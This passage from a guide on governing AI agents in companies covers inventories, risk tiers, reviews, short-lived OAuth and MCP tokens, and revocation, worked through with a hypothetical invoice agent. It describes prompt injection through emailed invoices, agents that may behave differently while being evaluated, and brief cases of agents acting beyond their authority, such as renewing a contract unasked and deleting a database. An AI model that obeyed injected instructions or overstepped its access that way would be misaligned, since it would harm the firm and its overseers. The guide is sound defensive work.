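| Users | Who can give it work? | Accounts staff |
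| Identity | What name do the logs show? | Its own accounts in finance and purchasing; an application in the mail system |
| Credentials and scopes | What lets it in, and what does each allow? | Mail: read every mailbox, send from the accounts mailbox. Finance: API key with the accounts payable manager role. Purchasing: service account that can read orders |
| Tools | What can the model call? | Read mail, look up orders, enter payments, email suppliers |
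| Data reached | What can it read? | About 500 mailboxes, all purchase orders, supplier and payment records |
| Actions | What can it change? | Create and approve payments; send email outside the firm. Not yet checked: suppliers' bank details |
| Autonomy | When does a person step in? | Never; an incoming invoice starts it and nobody approves its steps |
| Outside content | Who can put text in front of the model? | Anyone who can email any employee |
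| Model and version | What chooses its actions? | The platform's default model, which the vendor can change |
| Expiry | When does its access end unless someone renews it? | Never |
| Last review | When did someone last check all this? | No review yet |
| Off switch | Who can stop it, and how? | IT duty manager: pause it on the platform, delete the finance key, remove the mail permissions and disable the purchasing account |

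Listing the agent's tools beside its credentials is a useful check, because if a tool has no matching credential, either the record is incomplete or the tool uses someone else's access. The firm's search found a mail application and a finance key, but the agent also looks up purchase orders, so it must have a way into the purchasing system.

The "actions" row should list every action the agent's credentials allow, including any that the tools' descriptions leave out. Together with the data row, it shows the agent's blast radius, meaning the most damage the agent could do with its access.

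Autonomy needs its own row because it can't be inferred from permissions. IF4IT distinguishes autonomy, how independently an agent operates, from authority, what it may affect. An agent that compiles a sales report every night without supervision has high autonomy and low authority. An agent that proposes deletions in a live database and waits for approval each time has low autonomy and high authority. These two agents need different controls, but a single "risk level" would hide the difference between them. The invoice agent has both high autonomy and high authority.

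IF4IT's minimum list includes data sources but has no separate field for outside content. Outside content should have its own field because an agent that reads text from strangers is more exposed to prompt injection.

The entries that look least complete may be the most useful to a reviewer. "Never" under expiry and "no review yet" show where to start, and an unfixed model version means a vendor's update could change how the agent behaves without the firm changing anything. IF4IT would also record the agent's prompts, which here means the firm's standing instruction. A link to the current text is enough, since a pasted copy would soon be out of date.

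### What practitioners want

*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) provides some evidence about what organisations want from these records. It draws on interviews with ten AI governance practitioners and other experts at companies expanding their use of agents, and on a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. It reports near-universal agreement among the practitioners that an inventory has to come first, showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. One said, "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex".

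The interviewees also wanted an agent card for each agent, a standard summary somewhat like a nutrition label. It would list the agent's owner, developer, risk assessment, inputs and outputs, abilities, level of autonomy, and the tools and other agents it interacts with. The invoice agent's record already contains most of this, but "evidence of least privilege" is worth adding. Least privilege is the rule that each identity gets only the access its task requires, and a card would have to show that the agent meets it. For the invoice agent, a log showing that nearly all invoices arrive in one mailbox would be evidence that it doesn't need access to the other 499.

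The users row matters because an agent can give people access to data their own accounts can't reach. A governance professional in healthcare described a colleague with access to patient records who builds an agent and shares it with someone who lacks that access. The second person can then get the records through the agent. A record that lists an agent's users next to the data it reaches would reveal the problem, but a check of user accounts wouldn't, because neither person's own permissions have changed.

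The paper's call for agent inventories and cards comes from ten interviews. Its survey, with a sample of 370, lends only limited support to agent registries because the results concern other measures. In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic blocking of agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. The paper doesn't explain how the interviewees were recruited. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they thank the company's governance experts for informing the empirical work, so some of the views may come from inside the company. The study is a good source of ideas for fields, but it doesn't test whether companies with agent cards have fewer incidents.

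Elsayed and Jones suggest that software should generate the cards from agent platforms and keep them up to date. This would work well for scopes, tools and model versions, which platforms can often report, but badly for purpose and ownership. Software can show who created an account, but not whether that person has agreed to answer for what the agent does.

### What counts as one agent

The invented firm's rule of one record per deployment is harder to apply when agents are copied or create other agents. Suppose the firm's sales team builds a template for an agent that answers routine email, and 40 salespeople each switch on a copy. Each copy runs ten times a day, and each run creates four sub-agents to look things up. The firm could truthfully report one template, 40 copies, or 2,000 running agents a day (400 main runs and 1,600 sub-agents).

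OMB's unit is the scenario, which avoids this problem, but one scenario can involve several agents with different access, and one agent can serve several scenarios. The totals also depend heavily on what agencies decide to include. NASA's count rose from 18 uses in 2024 to 425 in 2025, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the increase reflected changes in reporting, including newly listed research projects, more than any major change in actual use.

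For an inventory that exists to control access, it makes sense to start a new record wherever the permissions or the owner differ. Here is how that might work in the harder cases:

- **Copies of a template.** The template gets the full record, with a list of the people who use it. Under delegated access, each copy reaches whatever its user can reach, so the sales director's copy may need its own record. So does any copy to which somebody adds a tool.
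- **Sub-agents.** The parent's record states whether it can create them, how many, and what access it passes on. A sub-agent with its own lasting credential, or with any access the parent lacks, gets a separate record.
- **Agents that exist for minutes.** No one can fill in a form for an agent that will be gone before they finish. The record describes whatever creates these agents and sets limits on them, and a log keeps each run's start, end, user and permissions alongside the record number.

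Sub-agents are the hardest of these to track. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes agents passing instructions and credentials down chains where responsibility is not clearly assigned and the links are rarely verified cryptographically. One model in the paper records each delegation between agents as a separate, verifiable relationship. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees wanted something simpler, a map of the agents and tools each agent connects to, directly or through one or two others. A firm can build a basic version by listing the record numbers of connected agents in each agent's entry. But the map won't extend beyond the firm, so it may miss agents that an outside vendor's agent connects to.

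### Registries that software can read

People read the inventory record, but a login service deciding whether to issue a token needs an entry it can check in milliseconds. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five designs for such entries. The designs serve different purposes, and only some are relevant to access.

| Design | What an entry records | Who vouches for it | How it could keep an agent out |
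|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | An MCP server's description and version | The publisher, who proves control of a GitHub account and sometimes a web domain | It can't by itself; each application chooses which servers to use |
| A2A Agent Card | An agent's skills, address and accepted login methods | The agent's operator, on its own website | The agent can reject callers without valid credentials, but the card plays no part in that check |
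| AGNTCY Agent Directory Service | Skills, plus the models, tools and data an agent depends on, and its cost and compliance limits | The publisher, through a digital signature | A company can refuse to run agents whose records fail verification |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | An agent's identity in a company's own directory, with its access policies | The company's administrators | The login service can apply the policies when the agent asks for access |
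| NANDA Index | A short signed pointer to a fuller description of abilities and certifications | Outside issuers, who sign individual claims | Other systems can check whether an issuer has withdrawn a claim |

The MCP Registry lists servers that offer tools, so it isn't strictly a registry of agents, but it is useful for the "tools" row of a record because it shows who published a server and which version is current. It holds only descriptions of the servers and leaves the security of the code to the sites that host it.

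A2A, short for Agent2Agent, is a protocol that Google introduced so that agents from different companies can find each other and hand over tasks. An agent's A2A card describes what the agent offers and how other agents can log in to it. A security reviewer instead needs to know what the agent itself can log in to. A card for the invoice agent might list "invoice matching" as a skill and omit the 500 mailboxes the agent can access.

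AGNTCY and NANDA add cryptographic signatures. A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement can still be false. If the IT employee signed a record describing the invoice agent as read-only, the signature would be valid even if the agent could pay suppliers. NANDA reduces this problem by having outside authorities sign claims, though someone then has to decide which authorities to trust. Its credentials can expire in under five minutes, and Singh and colleagues say a withdrawal takes effect in under a second. By contrast, other systems receive a change to an A2A card only when they next fetch the card.

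Entra Agent ID comes closest to what the invented firm needs, because the same service lists the agent and grants it access. Agents built in Copilot Studio or Azure AI Foundry appear in its directory automatically. But blocking the invoice agent there wouldn't stop its payments, because its finance key doesn't go through Microsoft's login service.

Singh and colleagues had little technical documentation for Entra in 2025 and put off a full analysis, so their comparison has the least detail on the design that many companies could adopt most easily. They are also building NANDA and working with AGNTCY, which is a reason for caution about their preference for decentralised designs. That preference makes more sense for agents that deal with unknown parties across the internet than for a company's own agents, because the company already has a central authority in its IT department.

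None of the five designs could replace the inventory record because, as Singh and colleagues describe them, they have no place for some of its most important entries, such as when someone last reviewed the agent or how to shut it down everywhere at once. The firm could keep the full record in its inventory and copy only the identity, status, scopes and expiry date into the registry, under the same record number. When the head of accounts payable changes the status to "suspended", software should update the registry immediately, because a person who has to make the same change in two places will eventually forget one of them.

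## Reviewing an agent before and after it gets access

The invoice agent's record still gives its status as "found, not approved". Before anyone at the invented firm changes that, someone has to decide which of its permissions it should keep. A review form for chat-style tools won't help much. It asks what staff type into the tool, whether the vendor keeps it, and whether the answers are reliable enough for the work. These questions also apply to an agent, but four others matter more:

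- What can it change?
- Can anyone undo the change?
- Who can influence what it reads?
- Who answers for what it does?

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) combines the first two into the "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing an agent can do before an independent person or system has to make another decision. For the invoice agent, this includes creating a fake invoice and approving its payment.

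### From threat model to decision

A review starts with a threat model, a written account of how the agent could cause harm. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends mapping every route that untrusted data can take through the system. In the invoice agent, one route runs from a stranger's email through the model to the payment tool. The reviewer should look for a check on that route that doesn't depend on the model, which the invoice agent lacks.

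The threat model should also cover harm that occurs without an attacker. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, an invoice agent detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoice processing running. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract.

Next, the agent's owner submits an access request with a reason for each permission. Written reasons would probably have exposed two of the IT employee's shortcuts, access to every mailbox and the power to approve payments. IMDA adds a rule of thumb that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have. Under that rule, an IT employee who can't approve payments couldn't set up an agent that can.

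The firm then tests the agent in a separate environment, such as a copy of the finance system with invented suppliers and no connection to the bank. IMDA suggests testing whether the agent completes the task, follows procedure, calls the right tools with the right inputs, and copes with errors. It also describes a test of access boundaries at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. The consultancy Knovel Engineering logged in to the company's internal agent through seven user accounts with different access rights and asked indirect questions about business areas those users weren't allowed to see. It compared the replies with those that authorised users received to check for leaks.

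An agent can respond differently to the same input, so the number of test runs matters. If the invoice agent handles 100 test invoices without a serious error, its true error rate could still be about 3%, because an agent with that rate would pass all 100 about one time in twenty. At 1,000 invoices a month, that is 30 serious errors. The firm would need about 3,000 runs without a serious error to be as confident that the rate was below one a month, and the test invoices would have to resemble real ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A good test result is therefore a reason to start a limited release, but not to grant full access.

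Someone other than the agent's builder should decide whether to approve it. At PwC Singapore, according to IMDA, the owner of a report-drafting system is accountable for its use, while a separate technology risk team advises on controls and access rights. The decision-maker can also choose not to use an agent. IMDA notes that fixed workflows suit some jobs better, and the six agencies suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs doing at all. An approval should state its conditions, the remaining risk and the date the approval expires.

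### Limited release and wider access

A firm can limit a first release by restricting who uses the agent, which tools it has or which systems it can reach. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did all three when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. It allowed only its own employees to use them, only on less critical systems and without MCP servers. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a process for approving MCP servers. By May 2026 it was beginning to extend access to developers at other agencies, with vendors and contractors to follow.

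*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes three patterns that form a natural sequence for smaller companies. A "read-first" agent can compare and draft but can't write to any system. A "prepare-and-approve" agent prepares records or messages for a person to confirm. A "standard-case" agent handles narrowly defined cases alone and escalates everything else. This position paper doesn't test the sequence in companies, but the sequence fits the invoice agent well. The agent could flag mismatches for a month, then prepare payments for a clerk to release. Three months of preparing payments would supply the 3,000 real cases needed for a convincing test.

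The firm should decide before the release what evidence would justify wider access. If clerks reject almost none of the agent's payments, the agent may be very accurate, or the clerks may have stopped checking. IMDA treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. The firm could test whether the clerks are still checking by slipping deliberately wrong payments into the queue and counting how many they catch. The six agencies want the same continuing evaluation to determine when to withdraw autonomy and access.

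### Sorting agents into tiers

Few firms can afford the full sequence for every agent, so they need tiers. IMDA separates factors that affect how bad a failure would be, such as write access, reversibility and sensitive data, from factors that affect how likely it is, such as autonomy and exposure to outside systems. Five factors are enough for a small firm:

| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk | Invoice agent |
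|---|---|---|---|
| Write access | Only reads | Pays, deletes, changes permissions or sends messages outside the firm | Pays suppliers and emails them |
| Reversibility | Staff can undo a change in minutes | Nobody can reliably undo it | The firm can't unsend an email and may not recover a payment |
| Data sensitivity | Routine internal information | Personal data, trade secrets or passwords | About 500 mailboxes |
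| Autonomy | A person approves each change | The agent acts alone | Acts alone |
| Untrusted content | Reads only what staff write | Reads text from strangers | Anyone can email an invoice |

Adding up scores would let a good result on one factor cancel a dangerous one on another. A simple set of rules avoids this:

- **Tier 3:** the agent can do something that nobody can reliably undo, without a person's approval. Sending confidential data outside the firm counts. It gets the full review.
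- **Tier 2:** the agent isn't in tier 3, but it can make changes, read sensitive data or read text from outsiders. It gets a threat model, an access check and a shorter test.
- **Tier 1:** the agent only reads routine information that staff wrote. It gets a short form.

The invoice agent is in tier 3. Having a person release every payment and email that leaves the firm is the one change that would move it to tier 2. To enforce this, the firm would have to remove the agent's right to approve payments and replace its permission to send email with one that only creates drafts. Removing the payment right alone would help, but the agent could still email the contents of 500 mailboxes to a stranger. Restricting it to one mailbox wouldn't be enough either, because it could still pay a fake invoice.

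Larger companies use more elaborate schemes. The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of agency, according to IMDA. Agents at low levels go through a light process, those at middle levels get an impact assessment, and those at high levels go to the company's enterprise architecture reviewers.

Dayos, a software company that IMDA also describes, sorts tasks instead of agents. Its IT support agent resolves 60% of tickets without an engineer, diagnoses another 30% for an engineer to approve, and doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. One agent can then work freely on easy tasks, provided its account lacks permission to carry out the forbidden ones.

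Dayos puts password resets and access requests in its lowest tier because they are "fully reversible". That tier seems too low, because an administrator can reset a password again but nobody can undo what an intruder read in the meantime. A reviewer should ask whether the firm can reverse an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

### Rules about combinations

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule against the worst effects of prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

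- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An attacker needs all three to get hostile text in, reach something valuable and do harm with it. If a task requires all three in one session, Meta wants human approval of the agent's actions or some other reliable check.

The invoice agent has all three. The firm could try to remove A by accepting invoices only from known suppliers, but an attacker who takes over a supplier's mailbox would get past that check. Removing B is impractical because the agent works in the finance system. That leaves C, and the firm can satisfy the rule by having a person release payments and emails.

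Another option is to split the work between two agents. One could read the emails and fill in a form with the supplier, order number and amount, while the second, with no access to the emails, checks the form against the order and pays. The form must accept only fixed kinds of entry, since a free-text "notes" box could carry hidden instructions from the first agent to the second. The check against the order would still be needed because a fake invoice with plausible figures would pass through the form.

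The rule has limits, many of which Meta acknowledges. It doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and people may approve requests without reading them. One example Meta considers acceptable is a coding agent with B and C, which can change production systems with little human involvement as long as it reads only trusted data. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database might well have met the rule, since no attacker was involved.

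The rule also treats every change alike, whether the agent edits a draft or pays €40,000. It works best as a quick way to find agents that need closer attention, alongside tiers based on which actions the firm can undo.

### Why approval expires

An approval applies to an agent with particular tools, permissions and instructions, and can go out of date when these change, as happened with the six agencies' procurement agent. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that organisations commonly decide on access implicitly when they deploy an agent, then have no way to verify that the access remains appropriate.

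Certain changes should trigger a new review straight away:

| Change | What could go wrong | Example with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or scope | Two harmless permissions become dangerous together | A browser lets it follow password-reset links |
| Update to an existing tool | A read-only connector gains a write action | The purchasing connector starts to allow changes to orders |
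| New model | The agent handles the same cases differently | The platform's default model changes |
| New owner | Nobody understands or accepts the old conditions | The head of accounts payable leaves |
| New connection to another agent | Another agent's errors or instructions reach it | A procurement agent starts sending it payment requests |
| Incident or odd behaviour | The threat model missed something | It pays an invoice that had no matching order |

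OpenAI recommends blocking a tool's new actions until the responsible owner has reviewed them. This is safer than relying on someone to notice an update, but it requires a gateway or similar control that distinguishes new actions from old ones. A vendor's model change is harder to block, so the firm should choose a fixed version if the platform offers one and otherwise rerun its tests on a schedule.

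It makes more sense to choose the depth of review by what a change allows the agent to do than by which part of the agent it affects. IMDA suggests a lighter process for minor changes such as refined prompts, and a full governance review for new models or more autonomy. But a short prompt edit can matter a great deal. Adding "pay invoices under €500 without matching" to the invoice agent's standing instruction removes its main check on those invoices.

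Triggers depend on someone noticing the change, so approvals also need an end date. The invented firm could reasonably recertify tier 3 agents every three months, tier 2 every six months and tier 1 once a year. At each recertification, the owner confirms that the firm still needs the agent, and the reviewer removes any permissions it hasn't used. If the owner doesn't reply, the agent's access should lapse after a warning, because otherwise agents that nobody looks after would keep their access the longest.

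A lapse could stop supplier payments, so someone must still know how to process an invoice by hand. IMDA warns that staff can lose this knowledge once agents take over routine work.

### Retiring an agent

Companies should retire an agent when nobody uses it, nobody will own it or another system has replaced it. They should revoke its authority as well as switch it off. OpenAI points out that these are separate operations, and ending a task may not cancel a token that another service already holds. The invented firm found an agent in its registry that had stopped but whose API key still worked.

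The inventory record serves as a checklist for retiring an agent. The firm withdraws each credential listed there, confirms that it no longer works, disconnects the agent's tools, and warns the people and other agents that rely on the agent's output. It then closes the record but keeps it with the logs, because it may discover an error, such as a wrong payment, months later.

### What the rules require

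Much of this process is advice. Singapore launched IMDA's framework in January 2026 and published version 1.5 in May. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The six agencies' guidance also creates no legal duties.

The EU AI Act is binding, but it has no separate category for agents. *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a note by the law firm ECIJA, reports that the Commission has confirmed that the Act covers agents (in the title, "AI brokers" means AI agents and "RIA" means the AI Act). Detailed guidance is scarcer, and the Commission called its thinking on agents "only preliminary" in an answer that predates the Act's latest amendments.

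The rules that apply to an agent depend mainly on its use. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, which brings legal duties on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. They classify a finance agent that processes invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. If the invoices contain personal data, data protection law applies whether or not the agent is high-risk.

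The legal category is therefore a poor substitute for an access tier. A read-only agent that ranks job applicants can be legally high-risk, while an agent that can empty a bank account may not be. Nannini and colleagues also argue that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Their first recommendation is that providers make a complete inventory of an agent's actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects.

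The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the start dates for high-risk AI duties in July 2026. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Older guides, including Kurtz and Krawiecka's, still give 2 August 2026 for the main high-risk duties.

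An EU disclosure duty already affects ordinary agents. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, the rule doesn't cover an agent that communicates only with machines. The invoice agent writes to people at suppliers, so if the firm is subject to EU law, it should probably put a notice in the agent's first email to each person.

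### Low-risk tasks in theory and practice

The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but some companies already use them beyond those limits. In IMDA's examples, an agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company, runs the monthly payroll, and Stability Solutions has 26 agents working around the clock in almost every department with access to as much information as possible.

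At Terminal 3, the human resources director sets each month which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware keeps salaries and bank details away from the agent and blocks actions outside those limits. Stability relies more on trust inside the company, but adds restrictions for an agent that talks to outsiders, including having staff vet incoming messages. Both companies supplied their accounts as examples of good practice, and neither account gives a failure rate.

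The agencies' guidance includes controls for high-stakes actions, such as requiring human approval as well as agreement among several agents. They also recommend starting with low-risk tasks and expanding gradually. The advice therefore works best as a default that a firm needs a good reason to depart from. To depart from it for payments, a firm would need at least limits that hold even if the model fails. For smaller companies, Koch and Wellbrock similarly consider invoice validation a suitable goal and autonomous high-value payments an unsuitable place to start. For now, an agent that only prepares payments would be enough for the invented firm.

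### Whether reviews keep pace

There is little direct evidence about how many agents now exceed what they were approved for. Koch and Wellbrock cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents' organisations were at least experimenting with agents, and a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Neither figure measures late or missing reviews, but an organisation that can't make that distinction would struggle to recertify an agent, because it couldn't tell which permissions the agent had used.

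But Koch and Wellbrock also cite research on industrial companies that built advanced agents and then held them back from production because they had no reliable way to verify the output.

The review workload depends heavily on what a firm counts as one agent. If a yearly review takes one working day per agent, the 300 approved agents at CrowdStrike's unnamed customer would occupy between one and two full-time reviewers. Reviewing all 18,000 agents that the software found would take about 80 reviewers. Reviewing each product once, and then only the copies whose access differs, could take far less time.

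## Limiting and revoking an agent's credentials

Suppose the invented firm decides, after its review, that the invoice agent should only prepare payments. The decision has no effect until somebody changes the agent's credentials, because the agent still has its permanent finance key and access to about 500 mailboxes. The firm needs to replace these with an identity used only by this agent and short-lived tokens with limited permissions.

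### From an identity to a token

The invoice agent could get a token for the finance system like this:

1. An administrator creates an identity for the agent in the firm's login service and lists the most it may ever do: read the accounts mailbox, read purchase orders and create draft payments.
2. When the agent's program starts, the platform it runs on confirms which program it is and gives it a short-lived proof of identity.
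3. The program presents this proof to the authorisation server, the part of the login service that issues tokens. It asks for a token for one system and one kind of action.
4. The server compares the request with the administrator's list. It issues a token that names the agent, the finance system and the permitted action, and that expires after 15 minutes.
5. The program sends the token with every request. The finance system checks the server's signature, the expiry time, the permitted action and whether the token is meant for the finance system at all.
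6. When the token expires, the program asks for another.

The program gets separate tokens for mail and purchasing, so a thief who copies the finance token can't read the mailbox with it.

Step 2 uses workload identity, in which the infrastructure identifies a program by checking what is running and where. The main open standard is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. South describes software built on it that issues identity documents that expire quickly and renew automatically, so the program needs no permanent key. Of the five protocols Otsuka and colleagues assess, they rate only SPIFFE as ready for production. But they stress that it proves only that a trusted process is connecting. The agent's proof of identity stays valid even if the model follows an instruction hidden in an invoice. SPIFFE also depends on control of the infrastructure, so a supplier that can't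 see into the firm's systems has no basis for trusting the result.

Steps 3 to 5 use OAuth and its extensions. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists the useful ones. Resource indicators restrict a token to one recipient, and Rich Authorization Requests let a token carry structured details. An ordinary scope, by contrast, is just a label, such as "create payments". *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that such a label covers a kind of operation but not the particular values a task requires. A server that checks only the scope therefore cannot distinguish a €40 payment from a €40,000 one. A firm that wants a maximum amount has to put it in the structured details or enforce it in the finance system. Enforcing it in the finance system is probably easier, since older finance systems are unlikely to read the details.

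### When the agent acts for a person

If the firm also lets staff send the agent requests, the token should identify both the employee and the agent. In OAuth token exchange, the agent's program sends the server the employee's token and its own proof of identity, and receives a new token with narrower permissions. The new token lists the employee as the person who delegated the work and the agent as the software doing it. South contrasts this with impersonation, where the agent uses the employee's own login.

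Naming both makes it possible to apply a simple rule: an agent acting for a user should have at most the overlap of the user's rights and its own. Here is how the rule would work for a warehouse employee:

| Action | Employee's own rights | Agent's own rights | Employee's rights through the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read purchase orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record a delivery | Yes | No | No |
| Create a draft payment | No | Yes | No |

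If the warehouse employee asks for a draft of a €3,000 payment to a friend's company, an agent that uses only its own rights could become a confused deputy and create it. Under the overlap rule, the server won't issue a token for drafting payments on the employee's behalf. The model takes no part in this check, so a persuasive request can't change the result.

The rule doesn't work when an email starts the agent, because the sender has no rights in the firm's systems. Under the rule, the sender's and agent's rights wouldn't overlap, so the agent couldn't do anything. The agent therefore has to work under its own rights, and the only protection is to keep those narrow. The rule also can't stop a hidden instruction from making the agent use rights it shares with a clerk.

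An agent can also leak information through its replies. South recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output. For example, an agent that answers in a chat channel with five members should use only information that all five are allowed to read.

Access should narrow again when an agent hands part of a task to a sub-agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that the parent agent pass on only the strict subset of its access that the smaller task requires. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single handover well, but that no deployed standard lets a system verify a chain of several handovers.

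### What MCP requires

An agent that reaches its tools through MCP can get some of these protections from the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision dated 28 July 2026, ties each token to one server. The agent's program must name the server when it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must not pass on the tokens it receives. Without these rules, whoever ran a calendar server could take an agent's token and try it on the finance server. Dissanayaka (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that the revision made firm requirements out of lessons from this kind of mix-up and from confused-deputy failures.

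These requirements apply only to servers that use authorisation, which is optional in MCP. They also don't cover servers that run on the same computer as the agent and communicate with it directly. Those servers take their credentials from the computer's environment, often as an ordinary key in a settings file. An inventory entry for an MCP connection should therefore record how the server checks its callers.

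MCP also has a procedure for agents that start with little access. If a token's scope is too small, the server refuses the request and names the scope required, and the program can then request a broader token. This "step-up" suits least privilege, but the program is supposed to request the new scope together with all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any. An agent that works through varied tasks could therefore end the day with every scope it needed once. The simplest remedy is to end the session after each task and start again with the original small set of scopes.

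The Agentic AI Foundation describes an addition called Enterprise Managed Authorization, under which the company's login service controls who may use which MCP server, so individual employees don't have to make these decisions.

### Keeping the key away from the model

Some systems accept only an API key, and the firm's finance system may be one of them. A broker is a program that holds such a key and sits between the agent and the system. The agent's program sends its short-lived token and the request to the broker, which checks both, attaches the key and forwards the request. South describes gateways that do this for older services that can't recognise agents.

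A broker keeps the key out of the model's input and the agent's files, so the model can't put it in an email or use it for something else. A broker would have kept PocketOS's token out of the file where the agent found it.

The key still has all its permissions, so the broker has to refuse any request to approve a payment. It also has to record which agent made each request, since the finance system's log will show only the key. The firm must replace the old key when it installs the broker, because any existing copy could still be used to bypass the broker.

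### Checking every action

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend verifying an agent's identity and authorisation for each request at a central "policy decision point". In the usual arrangement, as South explains, one component intercepts the request and a separate one decides whether to allow it under the current rules. This lets the security team change a rule in one place without modifying the agent.

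A system can check every request and still rely on old information. Suppose an agent started at 8:00 and obtained a 15-minute token at 10:00 to draft payments for a clerk. At 10:05 the clerk moves to the sales team and loses all payment rights.

| What the finance system relies on | When the agent stops drafting payments for the clerk |
|---|---|
| A check when the agent started | When somebody restarts the agent |
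| The token, on every request | 10:15 |
| The current rules, on every request | 10:05 |

Checking the current rules adds a short delay to each request. If the decision point fails, the firm has to choose between stopping the agent and letting requests through unchecked. The firm could reasonably rely on tokens when the agent reads purchase orders and check the current rules before every draft payment.

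A useful check covers more than the tool's name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which to apply least privilege, including which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, values such as the recipient and amount, and how much data goes back to the model. For example, the finance system might return only an order's total and leave out the supplier's bank details.

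The software around an agent should enforce any refusal that a program can check. *SudoBench* (2026) tests whether agents in a fictional consulting firm respect limits on who may ask for what, and its results support this approach. They also show that model training needs to reduce failures on authorised requests.

### The invoice agent in numbers

Suppose the firm gives the invoice agent these limits:

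- **Mail:** it can read the accounts mailbox and no other, and can't send anything.
- **Payments:** it can create drafts of at most €5,000 each, no more than 40 an hour, and can't approve them.
- **Tokens:** each one lasts 15 minutes.

A thief who copies one finance token can use it for at most 15 minutes. At 40 drafts an hour, that is enough time for 10 drafts, worth up to €50,000 in total.

The agent itself can do more damage because it can renew its token. If a hidden instruction leads it to draft false payments and nobody notices for two hours, it can create 80 drafts, worth up to €400,000. The money leaves the bank only if a person approves the drafts.

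Changing one limit at a time shows which limits affect whom:

| Limits | Thief with one token | Agent, noticed after two hours |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 drafts, €50,000 | 80 drafts, €400,000 |
| Tokens last an hour | 40 drafts, €200,000 | 80 drafts, €400,000 |
| 20 drafts an hour | 5 drafts, €25,000 | 40 drafts, €200,000 |
| At most €2,500 each | 10 drafts, €25,000 | 80 drafts, €200,000 |

Short token lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen token, but they don't restrain an agent that can renew its tokens. Limits on scope, amount and rate restrict both the thief and the agent. A firm worried mainly about mistakes or prompt injection would gain more from halving the agent's hourly limit than from shortening its token lifetimes.

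The calculation depends on how the firm enforces the limits. It has to enforce "40 an hour" as ten in any 15 minutes, because otherwise the thief could create all 40 drafts before the token expired. It must also count drafts per agent identity, because a per-token count would reset at every renewal. With a per-identity count, the thief and the agent share one allowance, so genuine invoices would start to fail, which might be the first sign of the theft.

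A thief who steals both a token and whatever the program uses to renew it can keep getting new tokens, as the agent can. One defence is to tie each token to a cryptographic key that stays with the program, so that a copied token is useless without the key. South notes that FAPI, a security standard for high-risk financial interfaces, requires this.

The limits also create manual work. If invoices average €4,000, a fair number will exceed €5,000, and a clerk will have to enter those. The rate limit is much looser. A firm with 1,000 invoices a month receives about 50 each working day, so it could add a daily limit of 80 drafts with little inconvenience. This would prevent misuse from producing more drafts in a day than it could in two hours.

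None of these limits protects the mailbox. The intruder at Cloudflare exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, so a 15-minute token would have given them enough time. Restricting the agent to one mailbox does more to limit what an intruder can read, and an hourly limit on the messages it can fetch would also help.

### Revoking access

The obvious way to stop an agent is to disable its identity in the login service. The authorisation server then issues no new tokens, but other access can survive:

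| What still works | Why | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A token the agent already has | The finance system checks the signature and expiry time without asking the server | Block the agent in the finance system, or wait for the token to expire |
| A sub-agent's token | It may have its own expiry time | Refuse to renew any token that came from the disabled agent |
| A session with an outside service | The service runs its own login | Tell the service |
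| An API key | It has no link to the agent's identity | Delete the key |

The invoice agent could use its remaining token to create another ten drafts. If the firm disabled the identity after two hours and did nothing else, the total could reach 90 drafts, worth €450,000. Checking the current rules on every request would prevent those ten extra drafts.

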